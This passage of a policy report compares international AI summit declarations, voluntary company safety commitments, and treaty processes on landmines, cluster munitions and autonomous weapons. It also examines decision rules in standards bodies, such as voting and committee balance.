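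Another sentence changed late. In the version that EU governments received on 7 February, the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), participants had "worked towards a mapping" of existing AI governance. In the published statement, they only take note of discussions in other forums. The published wording was already in the draft of 30 January, though a government wary of global rules might prefer it to the 7 February version.

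### What the United States wanted removed

In an article reproduced by Storyfa as *UK and US snub France by refusing to sign AI summit declaration*, The Times reported that the United States had pushed to remove language about inclusive and sustainable AI and about international frameworks. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, cites The Times as also reporting that Washington wanted no mention of existential risk, environmental impacts or the United Nations.

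| Reported American request | Published statement |
|---|---|
| Remove "inclusive" and "sustainable" | Both remain, even in the title |
| Remove "taking into account international frameworks" | It remains |
| Do not mention the United Nations | It cites UN resolutions and backs a UN-led dialogue and scientific panel |
| Do not mention environmental impacts | It welcomes an observatory on AI's energy use |
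| Do not mention existential risk | It does not mention it, and neither did the January draft |

The organisers made no visible concession on the first four requests. They did omit existential risk, as the United States wanted, but they already had their own reasons to do so. Transformer reports that Anne Bouverot, who led the summit for France, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction".

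The evidence about these requests comes from unnamed sources, but their accounts are consistent. An official from a signatory country who was present for the talks told the Financial Times that language about multilateralism had put the Americans off, according to Unique Tokens' copy of the report, *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*. Vice President JD Vance's speech in Paris, which attacked excessive regulation, also fits that account.

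By refusing the American requests, the organisers kept the statement's wording but lost the signatures of the countries that mattered most for advanced AI. RUSI notes that the United States and the United Kingdom host most of the leading companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks. China signed the statement. The organisers lost little protection by going ahead without the two countries, because the statement would have placed no obligations on them.

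The Élysée's list numbers 58 countries but includes Estonia twice, so the correct total is 57. Four other countries that had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration are missing: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. RUSI says that several Bletchley countries refused to sign, but absence from the list alone does not show that a country refused.

### Britain's reasons

The UK government said that it agreed with much of the Paris statement but objected that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal adequately with national security, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. The second objection had some basis, because the Paris statement mentions neither cybersecurity nor biotechnology, and governments had expressed concern about both at Bletchley.

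A person close to the government gave the Financial Times a different reason, saying the wording was "too restrictive". heise online's *AI summit in Paris* mentions reports that the UK government saw little sense in a joint declaration without the United States, the leading AI nation. Downing Street denied that it was following the Trump administration and said it had acted in the national interest.

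None of these accounts attributes a specific drafting request to the UK. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, found it hard to see what in the statement the government could disagree with. The UK signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit, so it did not reject the whole event.

The government's public explanation became less convincing a year later, when the UK endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which does not mention governance or national security. The United States had endorsed it too, which fits the explanation that heise online reported. But two decisions are weak evidence, and the UK may have had less reason to object to a text with so little content.

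### The New Delhi draft

EU governments received a draft of the New Delhi declaration on 10 February 2026, nine days before leaders met. The draft, in the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), differs from the final text almost only in grammar and spelling. For example, the drafters corrected "we will work to fostering" to "we will work to foster". The mistake was still in the 13 February version, which Table.Media published.

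The draft's passage on security recognises the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". The phrase is unchanged in the final text, so the drafters must have settled it by 10 February. The draft is headed "revised", so at least one earlier version existed, but the Council's document does not show who proposed the phrase or what it replaced.

The Trump administration is an obvious candidate for having requested the phrase, because it opposed international oversight and preferred voluntary measures. India, the host, also had reasons to use it, since a text with few demands on companies would suit a summit devoted to spreading AI. Technology companies would have welcomed it too. The public record does not show whether any of them asked for it.

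The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the final declaration, even in passages on harmless matters such as scientific cooperation and worker training. Governments "take note" of seven initiatives, including a charter on access to AI resources and a playbook on training workers. Taking note does not imply approval, so a government could endorse the declaration without supporting any of the seven.

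"We totally reject global governance of AI," Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, said at the summit, according to ThePrint. The United States could still endorse the declaration because its signatories accepted no international oversight.

Reports disagree on how many endorsed it:

- News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) gave the first official total, 88 countries and international organisations.
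- Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) counted 86 countries and two organisations, which is the same total.
- Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) reported 89 countries and the EU.
- Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, citing the Indian government's press bureau, gives 91 countries and organisations.

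The official list in the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) has 89 entries: 87 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Global Government Forum probably counted all 89 entries as countries. The total also rose as more countries joined after the summit, which the Indian government announced in NeGD's *More countries join the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*.

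The New Delhi list includes the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Russia and Iran. All the Bletchley countries except Nigeria and Türkiye are on it. India therefore won back five of the six countries missing in Paris, including the two that mattered most, the United States and the United Kingdom, and kept nearly all the others.

### Promises that companies write for themselves

At the Seoul summit, companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to develop safety frameworks that set out how they would manage severe risks from their most advanced models. Each company wrote its own framework, so, as with ISO/IEC 42001, it decided how much the promise would require.

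By February 2025, many of the signatories had done what they promised, according to CSIS. None presented its framework at the official Paris event, where they preferred to show new products. RUSI reports that the participating organisations hastily arranged presentations on the frameworks in nearby hotels. The summit gave governments little opportunity to compare the frameworks.

Comparison was difficult in any case. Hersey (2025), in *Big tech voluntary pledges on AI reporting bring confusion, summit hears*, reported speakers' complaints that companies' responses to the various voluntary schemes were patchy. Some speakers thought only legislation would give a clear picture of the risks, although the G7's reporting process was starting to standardise the questions.

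Governments did worse with their own Seoul promise. They had wanted proposals on risk thresholds in time for Paris, but Transformer reported that the Paris statement contained neither thresholds nor a plan for developing them. Companies could complete their concrete task alone, but governments would have had to agree with one another on how much risk was too much.

In New Delhi, companies signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The word "Impact" took the place of "Safety" in the Seoul title, as it had in the names of the summits. The new commitments did not cancel the earlier ones, and companies could keep publishing and revising their safety frameworks.

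The most recent commitments are in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, according to *What's In A Name?* (2026) by the American law firm Arnold & Porter. The commitments are voluntary, and "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December.

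The accord goes further than the Seoul commitments in one respect, because outside auditors will check each company's work. However, the companies will hire the auditors themselves. The minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so for the first month the auditors may have little to apply except each company's own rules.

Meta joined the accord after refusing to sign the EU code, which suggests that it objects less to outside checks than to enforcement by a foreign regulator. The administration likewise seems to object more to international bodies, or to binding rules, than to scrutiny, since it rejected global governance in February but was asking companies to accept auditors by September. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes the federal approach in the summer of 2026 as voluntary, focused on security and intended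 to speed up adoption.

### Hosts or reluctant governments?

The summits' content may have changed because governments such as the United States were reluctant, or because each host had different priorities. The best evidence for the second explanation is that France had renamed the event the AI Action Summit before the Trump administration took office. In November 2024, France sent EU governments its rationale in the Council of the European Union's *AI Action Summit* (2024), which began with AI's huge opportunities for growth, innovation and social development. The Biden administration, which had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, was still in office at the time.

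France also had commercial reasons for its choices. At the summit, President Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI, and eTrade for all points out that France was also celebrating the success of Mistral, its leading AI developer. The Paris statement favours open AI models and opposes market concentration, and both positions would help a French company that competes with larger American ones.

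Safety lost ground in Paris mainly because the host wanted a different summit, although the organisers may also have softened the text on safety before Washington asked. Trump had won the election three weeks before France sent its rationale, and RUSI describes Paris partly as an adjustment to "post-election political realities". But the organisers kept the words that the new administration disliked most, which is hard to explain if they were mainly trying to please it. CSIS found that Vance and Macron agreed on giving less attention to rights and risks and more to opportunity.

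The New Delhi declaration omits the words "inclusive", "sustainable", "human rights", "governance" and "United Nations", which all appear in the Paris statement. India cannot have objected strongly to them, because it had co-chaired the Paris summit and signed its statement. If India wanted the United States to sign again, it had an obvious reason to leave them out, and the United States did sign.

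This is the strongest sign of American influence on any of the four declarations, but it is circumstantial. No published document records an American request, and India may have anticipated one. Other governments may also have disliked the Paris language. Russia, Iran, Saudi Arabia, Cuba and Myanmar endorsed the New Delhi text but not the Paris one, and some had little reason to welcome a reference to human rights or gender equality.

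The seven themes of the New Delhi declaration reflect India's priorities. They include affordable access to computing, skills training, and the use of AI in science and development, which many poorer countries wanted to discuss and which had received little space at Bletchley. India probably chose these themes itself, but the text may avoid contested wording about them to attract reluctant governments.

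### The EU after New Delhi

The EU endorsed all four texts. The European Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026) presents this support as a way to strengthen global AI governance, although the declaration does not mention governance. Because it had the AI Act, the EU gave up little protection at home by accepting a weak text, as with the Council of Europe's treaty.

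After the Paris summit, some European officials who doubted the value of the summits told CSIS that they were considering calling for an end to them and concentrating on existing efforts, including the UN's scientific panel on AI. The Paris statement had supported that panel and a UN dialogue on governance, but the New Delhi declaration mentions neither. China proposed an alternative, the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which it was still building up in the summer of 2026, according to Brookings.

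## Landmines, cluster munitions and autonomous weapons

Governments have negotiated rules on landmines and on cluster munitions both in a UN forum that works by consensus and among willing states that could vote. The main military powers had a veto in the UN forum and never joined the treaties that the willing states produced. Talks on autonomous weapons have so far produced texts only in the UN forum.

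### The CCW and its consensus rule

That forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive injury or strike soldiers and civilians indiscriminately. It has 128 parties and five protocols, each covering a different kind of weapon. A state must accept at least two protocols and can ignore the rest. Because the parties adopt new protocols by consensus, a government can block or soften a protocol it would never have to join.

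Consensus has sometimes produced a ban. In 1995 the parties prohibited laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) cites this as proof that states can outlaw a weapon before its use spreads. But no army depended on such lasers, so states gave up little by agreeing to the ban.

### Two sets of rules on landmines

Many armies depended on anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them or comes close. In May 1996 the CCW's parties strengthened their protocol on mines without banning them. Anti-personnel mines must contain the equivalent of at least eight grams of iron so that detectors can find them. An army must fence and monitor its minefields or use mines that destroy themselves. At least 90% of these self-destructing mines must destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand may still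 work after 120 days. States could postpone complying with these technical rules for up to nine years.

Canada thought this was too little. In October 1996 its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign a complete ban. Austria wrote the first draft, and the final negotiations took place in Oslo in September 1997. Only governments that had endorsed the aim of a ban could take part fully, and they could decide by a two-thirds majority if they could not reach consensus.

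The United States joined the process a few weeks before the Oslo conference and asked for five changes.

| American request | Treaty as adopted |
|---|---|
| An exception for mines in Korea | No exceptions for any place, and no reservations |
| Permission to keep the anti-personnel mines that protect its anti-tank mines | Exempts anti-vehicle mines fitted with devices against tampering, but not separate anti-personnel mines |
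| A later start, through a nine-year delay or a demanding threshold for entry into force | Entry into force after 40 ratifications, then four years to destroy stockpiles |
| An easier right to withdraw when vital interests are at stake | Six months' notice, with no exit until any war the state is fighting has ended |
| Stronger verification | Annual reports, and fact-finding missions that a majority of parties can authorise |

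Four of these requests would have loosened the treaty and the fifth would have tightened it. Under a consensus rule, the United States could have blocked the treaty until it got at least some of them. But in Oslo it needed two-thirds of the votes to change the draft. American negotiators softened their requests, got a short delay to look for support and then withdrew the proposals without a vote. The conference adopted the ban the next day.

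The voting rule was only one reason for this result. States had to endorse a ban to participate fully, so most delegations had little sympathy for exceptions. It is also unclear what the United States would have given in return, since the Senate would still have had to approve the treaty.

In December 1997, 122 states signed the Mine Ban Treaty. It now has about 160 parties, which have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan stayed out, although all five accepted the weaker 1996 protocol on mines. The two agreements show the trade-off between depth and breadth, since the protocol, adopted by consensus, reached the main military powers, while the treaty required far more of a group that did not include them.

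For many years the United States followed much of the Mine Ban Treaty without joining it. It stopped producing anti-personnel mines and hardly used any after the 1991 Gulf War, though it sent some to Ukraine in 2024. The treaty does not fully explain this restraint, because the American moratorium on exports began in 1992, before the treaty existed. Russia, by contrast, has laid mines on a large scale in Ukraine.

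### The states that left

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have since left the treaty because of Russia's conduct. They gave notice in 2025, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. All five border Russia or its ally Belarus, and their governments argued that they could not give up a weapon that a likely attacker was using. Norway also borders Russia but stayed in the treaty. Ukraine could not withdraw in the middle of a war, under the clause that the United States had tried to loosen in Oslo. In July 2025, Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty, although the text does not provide for suspension.

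These departures are the best evidence that a treaty without the main military powers is fragile. But the ban had lasted more than 25 years before any state left it, and most of its parties do not face such a threat.

### Cluster munitions and the allies' clause

Cluster munitions scatter small bombs over a wide area. Many fail to explode on impact and can go off later when civilians disturb them. When the CCW's parties could not agree in November 2006 to negotiate a ban, Norway began a separate process. That process led to a conference in Dublin, which the United States did not attend, where 107 states adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in May 2008. As in Oslo, the rules allowed a two-thirds vote if consensus failed.

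The United States did not attend the conference that negotiated the ban on cluster munitions, but its allies did. Some of them, including the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and Japan, worried about joint operations with American forces. The draft treaty prohibited assisting anyone to use cluster munitions, so a British officer who helped plan a joint operation might have broken the law if the Americans used the weapons. American officials raised the same concern publicly during the conference.

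The result was Article 21, which was not in the main draft before the conference. It allows a party's forces to join military operations with states outside the convention, even if those states might use cluster munitions. The British officer could help plan the operation, but could not fire the weapons, or expressly request them where the choice of munitions was exclusively British. The article also requires parties to discourage others from using them.

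This case meets most of the tests for influence. The United States wanted the change, many of the states that accepted the convention had not wanted it, and the landmine treaty has no such article. But American allies had their own reason to ask for it, because their soldiers risked prosecution. American influence seems to have worked through this existing interest, and it did not require the United States to take part in the negotiations.

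The United States then tried the CCW again. In November 2011 it joined Russia, China and India in supporting a draft protocol that would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980 and regulated the rest, with delays of up to 12 years for some rules. About 50 states, many of them parties to the 2008 convention, objected that it would make newer cluster munitions legitimate again, and the attempt failed. The consensus rule protected the stricter treaty by letting states that had already accepted a ban block a weaker text. But their critics were right that the protocol would have covered the largest stockpiles, which the 2008 convention does not.

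| | Mines protocol, 1996 | Landmine treaty, 1997 | Cluster munitions convention, 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision rule | Consensus | Two-thirds if no consensus | Two-thirds if no consensus |
| Content | Limits on type and use | Complete ban | Ban on nearly all types |
| Parties | More than 100, including the main military powers | About 160, without them | About 110, without them |
| Stockpiles | No general duty to destroy | More than 55 million mines destroyed | All declared stocks destroyed, with about 179 million submunitions |

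The stockpile figures somewhat overstate the bans' effect, since governments are most willing to destroy weapons they no longer expect to need. Countries outside the 2008 convention have a poor record. Weeks after the Dublin conference, the Pentagon promised to stop using its least reliable cluster munitions after 2018, but it dropped that deadline in 2017, and from 2023 the United States supplied such weapons to Ukraine. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions in their war. Lithuania left the convention in March 2025.

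### Drafting rules for autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon can identify, select and attack a target without human intervention. One example is a drone that circles over an area and strikes whatever matches the heat pattern of a tank. The CCW's parties have discussed these weapons for more than ten years. In 2023 they told a Group of Governmental Experts to write, by consensus, the elements of a possible instrument, and they deliberately left open whether it would be binding.

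The group met for 30 days over three years. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, proposed a "rolling text" in 2024 that delegations amended at each session. The text followed a two-tier approach, which prohibits systems that cannot comply with the laws of war and regulates the others.

According to Varella (2026) in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, the United States refused in March 2026 to accept the term "human control", a central idea in the talks, and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. It argued, as did a few other delegations, that existing humanitarian law does not use such terms. Pakistan replied that the better test was whether the safeguards could deal with modern weapons. Many delegations found the American phrase too weak, because a commander can act in good faith and still have no means of stopping an attack. The group also held evening consultations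 that civil society could not attend.

The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, an automatic transcript, records the chair presenting it a few days later. He said the text requires "control and human judgment", so the word "control" was kept. American diplomats praised that passage and the group's first agreed description of an autonomous weapon.

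Other provisions did not survive. Human Rights Watch (2026), a campaign organisation that supports a ban, listed what the final version left out.

| Earlier text | Text of September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Systems should be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable | No reference to any of these |
| Coverage of design and development | Removed |
| Compliance with international law as a whole | Compliance with humanitarian law only |
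| Ethical considerations | Removed |

Predictability matters because a commander has to judge in advance whether the drone in the example could mistake an ambulance for a tank. The chair said that the text still requires users to understand a weapon's anticipated effects in different circumstances, which partly makes up for the loss of the predictability requirement. The text has no similar replacement for traceability. Investigators need records of what the system detected and who activated it, and without them it is harder to hold anyone responsible for a mistake.

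The evidence that reluctant states caused these cuts is unusually good. Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among those that insisted on changes. Austria complained that "a few delegations" had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, and Brazil said that every earlier version had included reliability, predictability and traceability. The earlier drafts therefore provide a text for comparison, which most of the AI cases lack. The public record does not show which government asked for which deletion.

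By then, 70 of the CCW's 128 parties wanted to start negotiations, but a few states had cut provisions that this majority supported. Any of the 70 could have blocked the report. They accepted it because they wanted an agreed text to take to the CCW's review conference in November.

There is nothing yet to sign, so it is still unclear whether Russia and the United States count as non-committing participants, but Russia's stated view makes it unlikely to commit.

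### What governments wanted next

At the September meeting, governments disagreed less about the report than about what should follow it.

| Government | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Russia | Existing law is enough; the group should remain a forum for discussion; each state should choose its own form of human control |
| United States | More time, probably several years, with technical subgroups and voluntary exchanges on national practice |
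| India | Continued deliberation; no stigma for new technologies; no parallel sets of rules |
| China | A mandate that every party can accept, agreed by consensus |
| Austria, Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand | Immediate negotiations |
| South Africa | Immediate negotiations, but only within the CCW |
| France | Willing to negotiate, but ready to accept whatever mandate wins consensus |

Russia also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians. India, which has a large civilian technology industry, wanted to keep military rules from restricting research. It also asked delegates to remember that states face different threats, an argument the Baltic states had just made about landmines.

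### The review conference of November 2026

The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reports that Russia blocked the adoption of the agenda at the opening in a dispute over the rights of observers. The five days of talks ran into the early hours of 21 November.

JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that seven states, among them Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the call for a binding protocol. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia held that existing law was sufficient. The parties instead gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument, and postponed deciding whether it will be binding until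 the drafting is complete.

The mandate's use of "elaborate" was a concession. According to Blick's *A Genève, 128 Etats posent les bases d'un cadre sur les robots* (2026), the conference's president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, said that some countries had rejected "negotiate" and accepted "elaborate". He did not name them. News reports differ on which country's opposition mattered most. The Associated Press story in Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) stresses Russian opposition, while a Swissinfo report reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) singles out the United States. Either country could have blocked the mandate alone, so the difference hardly matters.

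The result is close to the United States' September request for several more years and detailed technical work. It goes further than Russia wanted, because the group must now draft an instrument rather than only discuss one. The Swiss government called this a significant step forward. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate diluted, and the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

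Both assessments are defensible. The group will have a text to improve and a deadline, which it lacked for most of the past decade. But any party can refuse a binding protocol in 2028, and the states that want one will have spent two more years making concessions to governments that may never accept it. Armies are already using autonomous weapons, and each year of delay gives more of them a reason to resist a ban. The ban on blinding lasers succeeded partly because it came early enough to avoid this problem.

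### Moving the talks to the General Assembly

Some supporters of a treaty want to take the subject to the UN General Assembly, which can decide by vote. Its annual resolutions on autonomous weapons pass by large majorities. The 2025 resolution won 156 votes and, as Stop Killer Robots (2025) reports, called on the CCW's parties to complete their text "with a view to future negotiation". The next one was supported by 163 states, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

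The Assembly would also be open to more than 60 UN members that are not parties to the CCW. Acheson (2025) explains in *AWS Diplomacy Report, Vol. 2, No. 2* that the UN held consultations in New York in May 2025 partly to include delegations not represented in Geneva and partly to discuss a wider range of questions. A treaty from the Assembly could take up the ethical and human rights issues that the Geneva text dropped. The Philippines, which supports negotiations within the CCW, said in September that the subject was not mainly one for the great military powers.

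The CCW also has a way around the veto. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) points to Article 8 of the convention, which lets any party propose a new protocol and lets a majority, at least 65 states, call a negotiating conference open to every country. The 70 parties that wanted negotiations in September would be enough to call one. Panama suggested exploring this route.

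However, Article 8 requires such a conference to adopt a protocol in the same way as the convention itself, which states adopted by consensus in 1980. Russia or the United States could attend and argue that they still had a veto, so a majority can start negotiations more easily than it can finish them.

Opponents of a move to another forum reply that a treaty without the main producers would regulate little. Singapore made this argument most directly in September, saying that binding rules were the ideal but that a premature treaty could hardly be effective if the states most able to develop and use these weapons were not parties. South Korea wanted all the major states in the process, and India warned against parallel sets of rules. Russia also opposed other forums, but its argument is harder to separate from its interest in keeping a veto. South Africa also asked others not to take negotiations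 elsewhere, but its case cannot be dismissed in this way because it wanted them to begin immediately.

The landmine treaty gives some support to each side. It changed the conduct of most of the world's armies and may have influenced the United States, but it did not restrain Russia, and Russia's neighbours eventually left. Autonomous weapons would probably be harder to restrict by treaty. Inspectors can count mines and watch an army destroy them, whereas the difference between a remotely controlled drone and an autonomous one may be a software update. A government that had not joined a ban could deny using autonomy, which would weaken the public pressure through which a ban influences states that never signed it.

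The reply assumes, though, that the producers would join a text written to suit them. This is reasonable, since the United States and Russia accepted the 1996 mines protocol, but neither has promised to accept a binding protocol on autonomous weapons, however weak. If the 2028 text is both weak and voluntary, the states that stayed in Geneva will have given up stricter rules among themselves without binding the main producers.

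## Process designs that limit the influence of non-committing participants

Supporters of the landmine treaty left the forum where states that would never join had a veto, which limited those states' influence. Most bodies use milder methods. The EU had independent experts draft its code of practice, and the Council of Europe's treaty requires each state to declare how it will treat private companies. The table lists six other designs.

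| Design | Example outside AI | Use on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve final decisions for those who will apply the rules | Telecoms standards in the EU | Applies to the AI Act standards |
| Vote when consensus fails | UN food standards | Ballots in ISO, IEC, CEN and CENELEC, but not in the UN weapons talks |
| Cap each interest's share and fund weaker groups | ANSI's balance rule | The EU funds weaker groups, but neither AI standards committee has a cap |
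| Publish drafts, positions and employers | Internet standards | Drafts of the EU code and the Council of Europe treaty, but few positions and almost no employers |
| Keep a public fallback | EU product law | The Commission has the power but does not appear to have used it |
| Make staying outside costly | The Montreal Protocol | No AI treaty or declaration does this |

### Reserving the final decision

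A standards body can let outsiders help write a text without letting them decide whether to adopt it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2480* (2022) does this for standards that the Commission requests. Only national standards bodies may decide whether to accept a request, start the projects it needs, and adopt, revise or withdraw a standard. The rule has applied since July 2023, and the Commission may send requests only to organisations that follow it.

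Legislators were mainly worried about ETSI, the European telecoms standards body, where companies are members and vote directly. About a quarter of ETSI's members were small or medium-sized companies, according to Small Business Standards' *SBS comments on the amendment to Regulation 1025/2012 on European standardisation* (2022). Together they had only as many votes as the three members with the most votes, all of them non-European.

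CEN and CENELEC already voted by country, so the rule changed less there. They now leave these decisions to members from the European Economic Area, which is the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway (CEN and CENELEC, 2023). Experts from the United Kingdom, which is outside the area, can still help write the AI Act standards, but the UK's vote cannot stop a standard that the members from the area support.

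The regulation does not limit who drafts a standard. *Vulnerabilities of European telecommunication systems and the EU's concerns about ETSI's legitimacy* (de Vries, 2024) points out that a foreign company can also influence the vote by joining national committees through its European offices. Microsoft has done this in JTC 21, the committee that writes the AI Act standards. Small Business Standards had asked legislators to make national bodies consult all their stakeholders and seek consensus before voting. The binding text does not require this, although a recital says decisions should take national consultations into account.

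The think tank ITIF objected in *How the EU Is Using Technology Standards as a Protectionist Tool* (2022) that the European Parliament's version treated American companies like Chinese ones. De Vries proposes leaving ETSI's voting rules alone and adding a separate step in which Europeans choose which finished standards to use. The AI Act already has a step like this, because a standard has no special legal effect until the Commission cites it.

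### Voting when consensus fails

The Codex Alimentarius Commission, the UN's food standards body, prefers consensus but can decide by a simple majority of the votes cast. In July 2012 it voted on residue limits for ractopamine, a drug that keeps pigs lean. The United States and other meat exporters supported the limits, while the EU, which bans the drug and imports of meat from animals treated with it, opposed them.

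The limits had been waiting for final adoption since 2010. According to USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012), Ghana asked for a vote and the EU asked for a secret ballot. Members agreed to the secret ballot by 92 to 41, decided to proceed by 68 to 64, and adopted the limits by 69 to 67, so the final vote would have been tied if one government had switched sides.

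Codex standards are voluntary, but they can still affect governments that don't follow them, because WTO agreements give the standards extra legal weight, as they do with ISO standards. Food Safety News' *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Limits for Beef and Pork* explains that the limits made it easier for exporters to challenge importers' bans. The EU kept its ban. In conclusions that 3tres3 (2012) reprinted, EU governments complained that so narrow a vote undermined the standard's credibility.

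Here the non-committing participant wanted stricter protection than the text offered. Voting takes the veto away from every minority, including one that wants more safety. A voting rule that would stop a reluctant AI producer from weakening a text could also let exporters of AI systems outvote governments that want tighter limits.

Governments considered raising the threshold for adopting standards. The Council of the European Union's *Follow up to the adoption of a standard setting maximum residual levels* (2012), an early draft of the conclusions, suggested suspending work that lacked consensus. Some delegations wanted to require a large majority whenever a vote was unavoidable.

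Codex voted again in 2023, on limits for zilpaterol, a growth drug for cattle. The United Kingdom proposed a footnote about countries that did not accept the limits, and the EU proposed approving the limits without final adoption. The United States opposed both proposals. USDA's *Report of the United States Delegate* (2023) gives the final result as 88 votes to 49. The margin was much wider than in 2012, but neither drug's limits would have passed under the two-thirds rule that governments used for the landmine treaty.

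A voting rule helps a majority only if governments have already agreed to it. Negotiators of a UN treaty on plastic pollution have never agreed on one. The draft rules of procedure would let two-thirds of the members present and voting adopt a text as a last resort, but several governments, including India and Saudi Arabia, objected at the 2023 session in Paris. In June 2026 India still insisted that all decisions be made by consensus, and it opposed any cap on plastic production (ANI's *India Seeks Plastic Pollution Consensus, Safeguards Development Rights* (2026)).

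About 100 countries want the treaty to deal with the growth in plastic production, while the United States and Saudi Arabia oppose limits. KSL's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits* reports that the chair has offered delegates wording that would exclude production from the treaty's scope. He said that everybody must be able to accept the result, which is the logic of Underdal's law. Supporters of production limits need more allies as well as a different rule, because more than 180 countries have taken part in the talks and 100 votes would not reach two-thirds unless many of the others abstained.

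### Farrell and Simcoe's model of delay

Delay, the usual complaint about consensus, can help a committee choose well. Farrell and Simcoe (2009), in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, model two companies that each propose a standard. Each knows the quality of its own proposal but not its rival's. They cannot compromise or pay each other, so the committee has no standard until one gives in.

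If the committee adopts a proposal of quality *q*, its sponsor receives *Wq* and the other company receives *Lq*. *W* is larger than *L*, for example because the sponsor holds patents or has a product ready to sell. Farrell and Simcoe measure the sponsor's *vested interest* as *v* = (*W* − *L*) / *L*.

A company with a better proposal gains more from winning, but the quality of its proposal doesn't affect what it gets from conceding, because the rival's standard is then adopted. The company with the weaker proposal therefore concedes first, and the better standard wins. The time this takes is proportional to *v*, so companies that gain almost equally from either standard agree almost at once.

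Farrell and Simcoe then add a neutral participant who cannot judge quality but can end the contest by picking a proposal at random. The table applies their formulas to proposals whose quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and shows the average quality of the chosen standard, reduced for the time lost. Choosing the better proposal immediately would score 0.67.

| Winner's payoff compared with the loser's | Wait until one side gives in | Toss a coin immediately | Let a neutral participant end the contest at the best time |
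|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 2 times | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 3 times | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

When vested interests are weak, waiting for consensus works well and a neutral participant adds little. When the winner gets three times as much as the loser, even an immediate coin toss is better than waiting for full consensus. The best rule lets the weakest proposals drop out before breaking the deadlock, and breaks it sooner when vested interests are stronger.

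A committee could get a similar effect by lowering its voting threshold and giving neutral members the deciding votes. But lowering it too far would lose the information that waiting reveals. Farrell and Simcoe also warn that companies could manipulate a very low threshold, because rival proposals usually have coalitions of different sizes behind them.

The model assumes that both companies prefer either standard to having none, so both lose by waiting. This assumption fits AI safety rules badly, because a company or government that would rather have no rule gains from every month of delay and may be the last to give in even if its proposal is the worst. Farrell and Simcoe acknowledge that the process rewards willingness to wait, which may reflect something other than quality. For safety rules, this strengthens the case for a deadline or a vote.

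The model also suggests that committees should start before vested interests grow, as governments did with blinding lasers. Meeting more often should help little if members are waiting for one another to concede. Farrell and Simcoe cite a 1994 report that the IEC had cut approval and publication time by 60%, while the earlier stages took as long as before. CEN and CENELEC's shortcut for the AI Act standards, skipping the final vote, also saves time only at the end of the process, and the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 arose much earlier.

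Committees also avoid deadlock by including rival options in the same text. An early computer networking standard included incompatible options because more than one system already had users. The Council of Europe's clause on private companies takes a similar approach. The drawback in both cases is that two parties can follow the same text and do different things.

### Balancing a committee

ANSI, the American standards organisation, limits the share of a committee that any one interest group can hold. Under its 2006 rules, which Farrell and Simcoe quote, "no single interest category may constitute a majority" of the body that approves a standard. The categories include producers, users, consumers and general-interest members such as academics. For safety standards, ANSI has traditionally set a stricter limit of one third.

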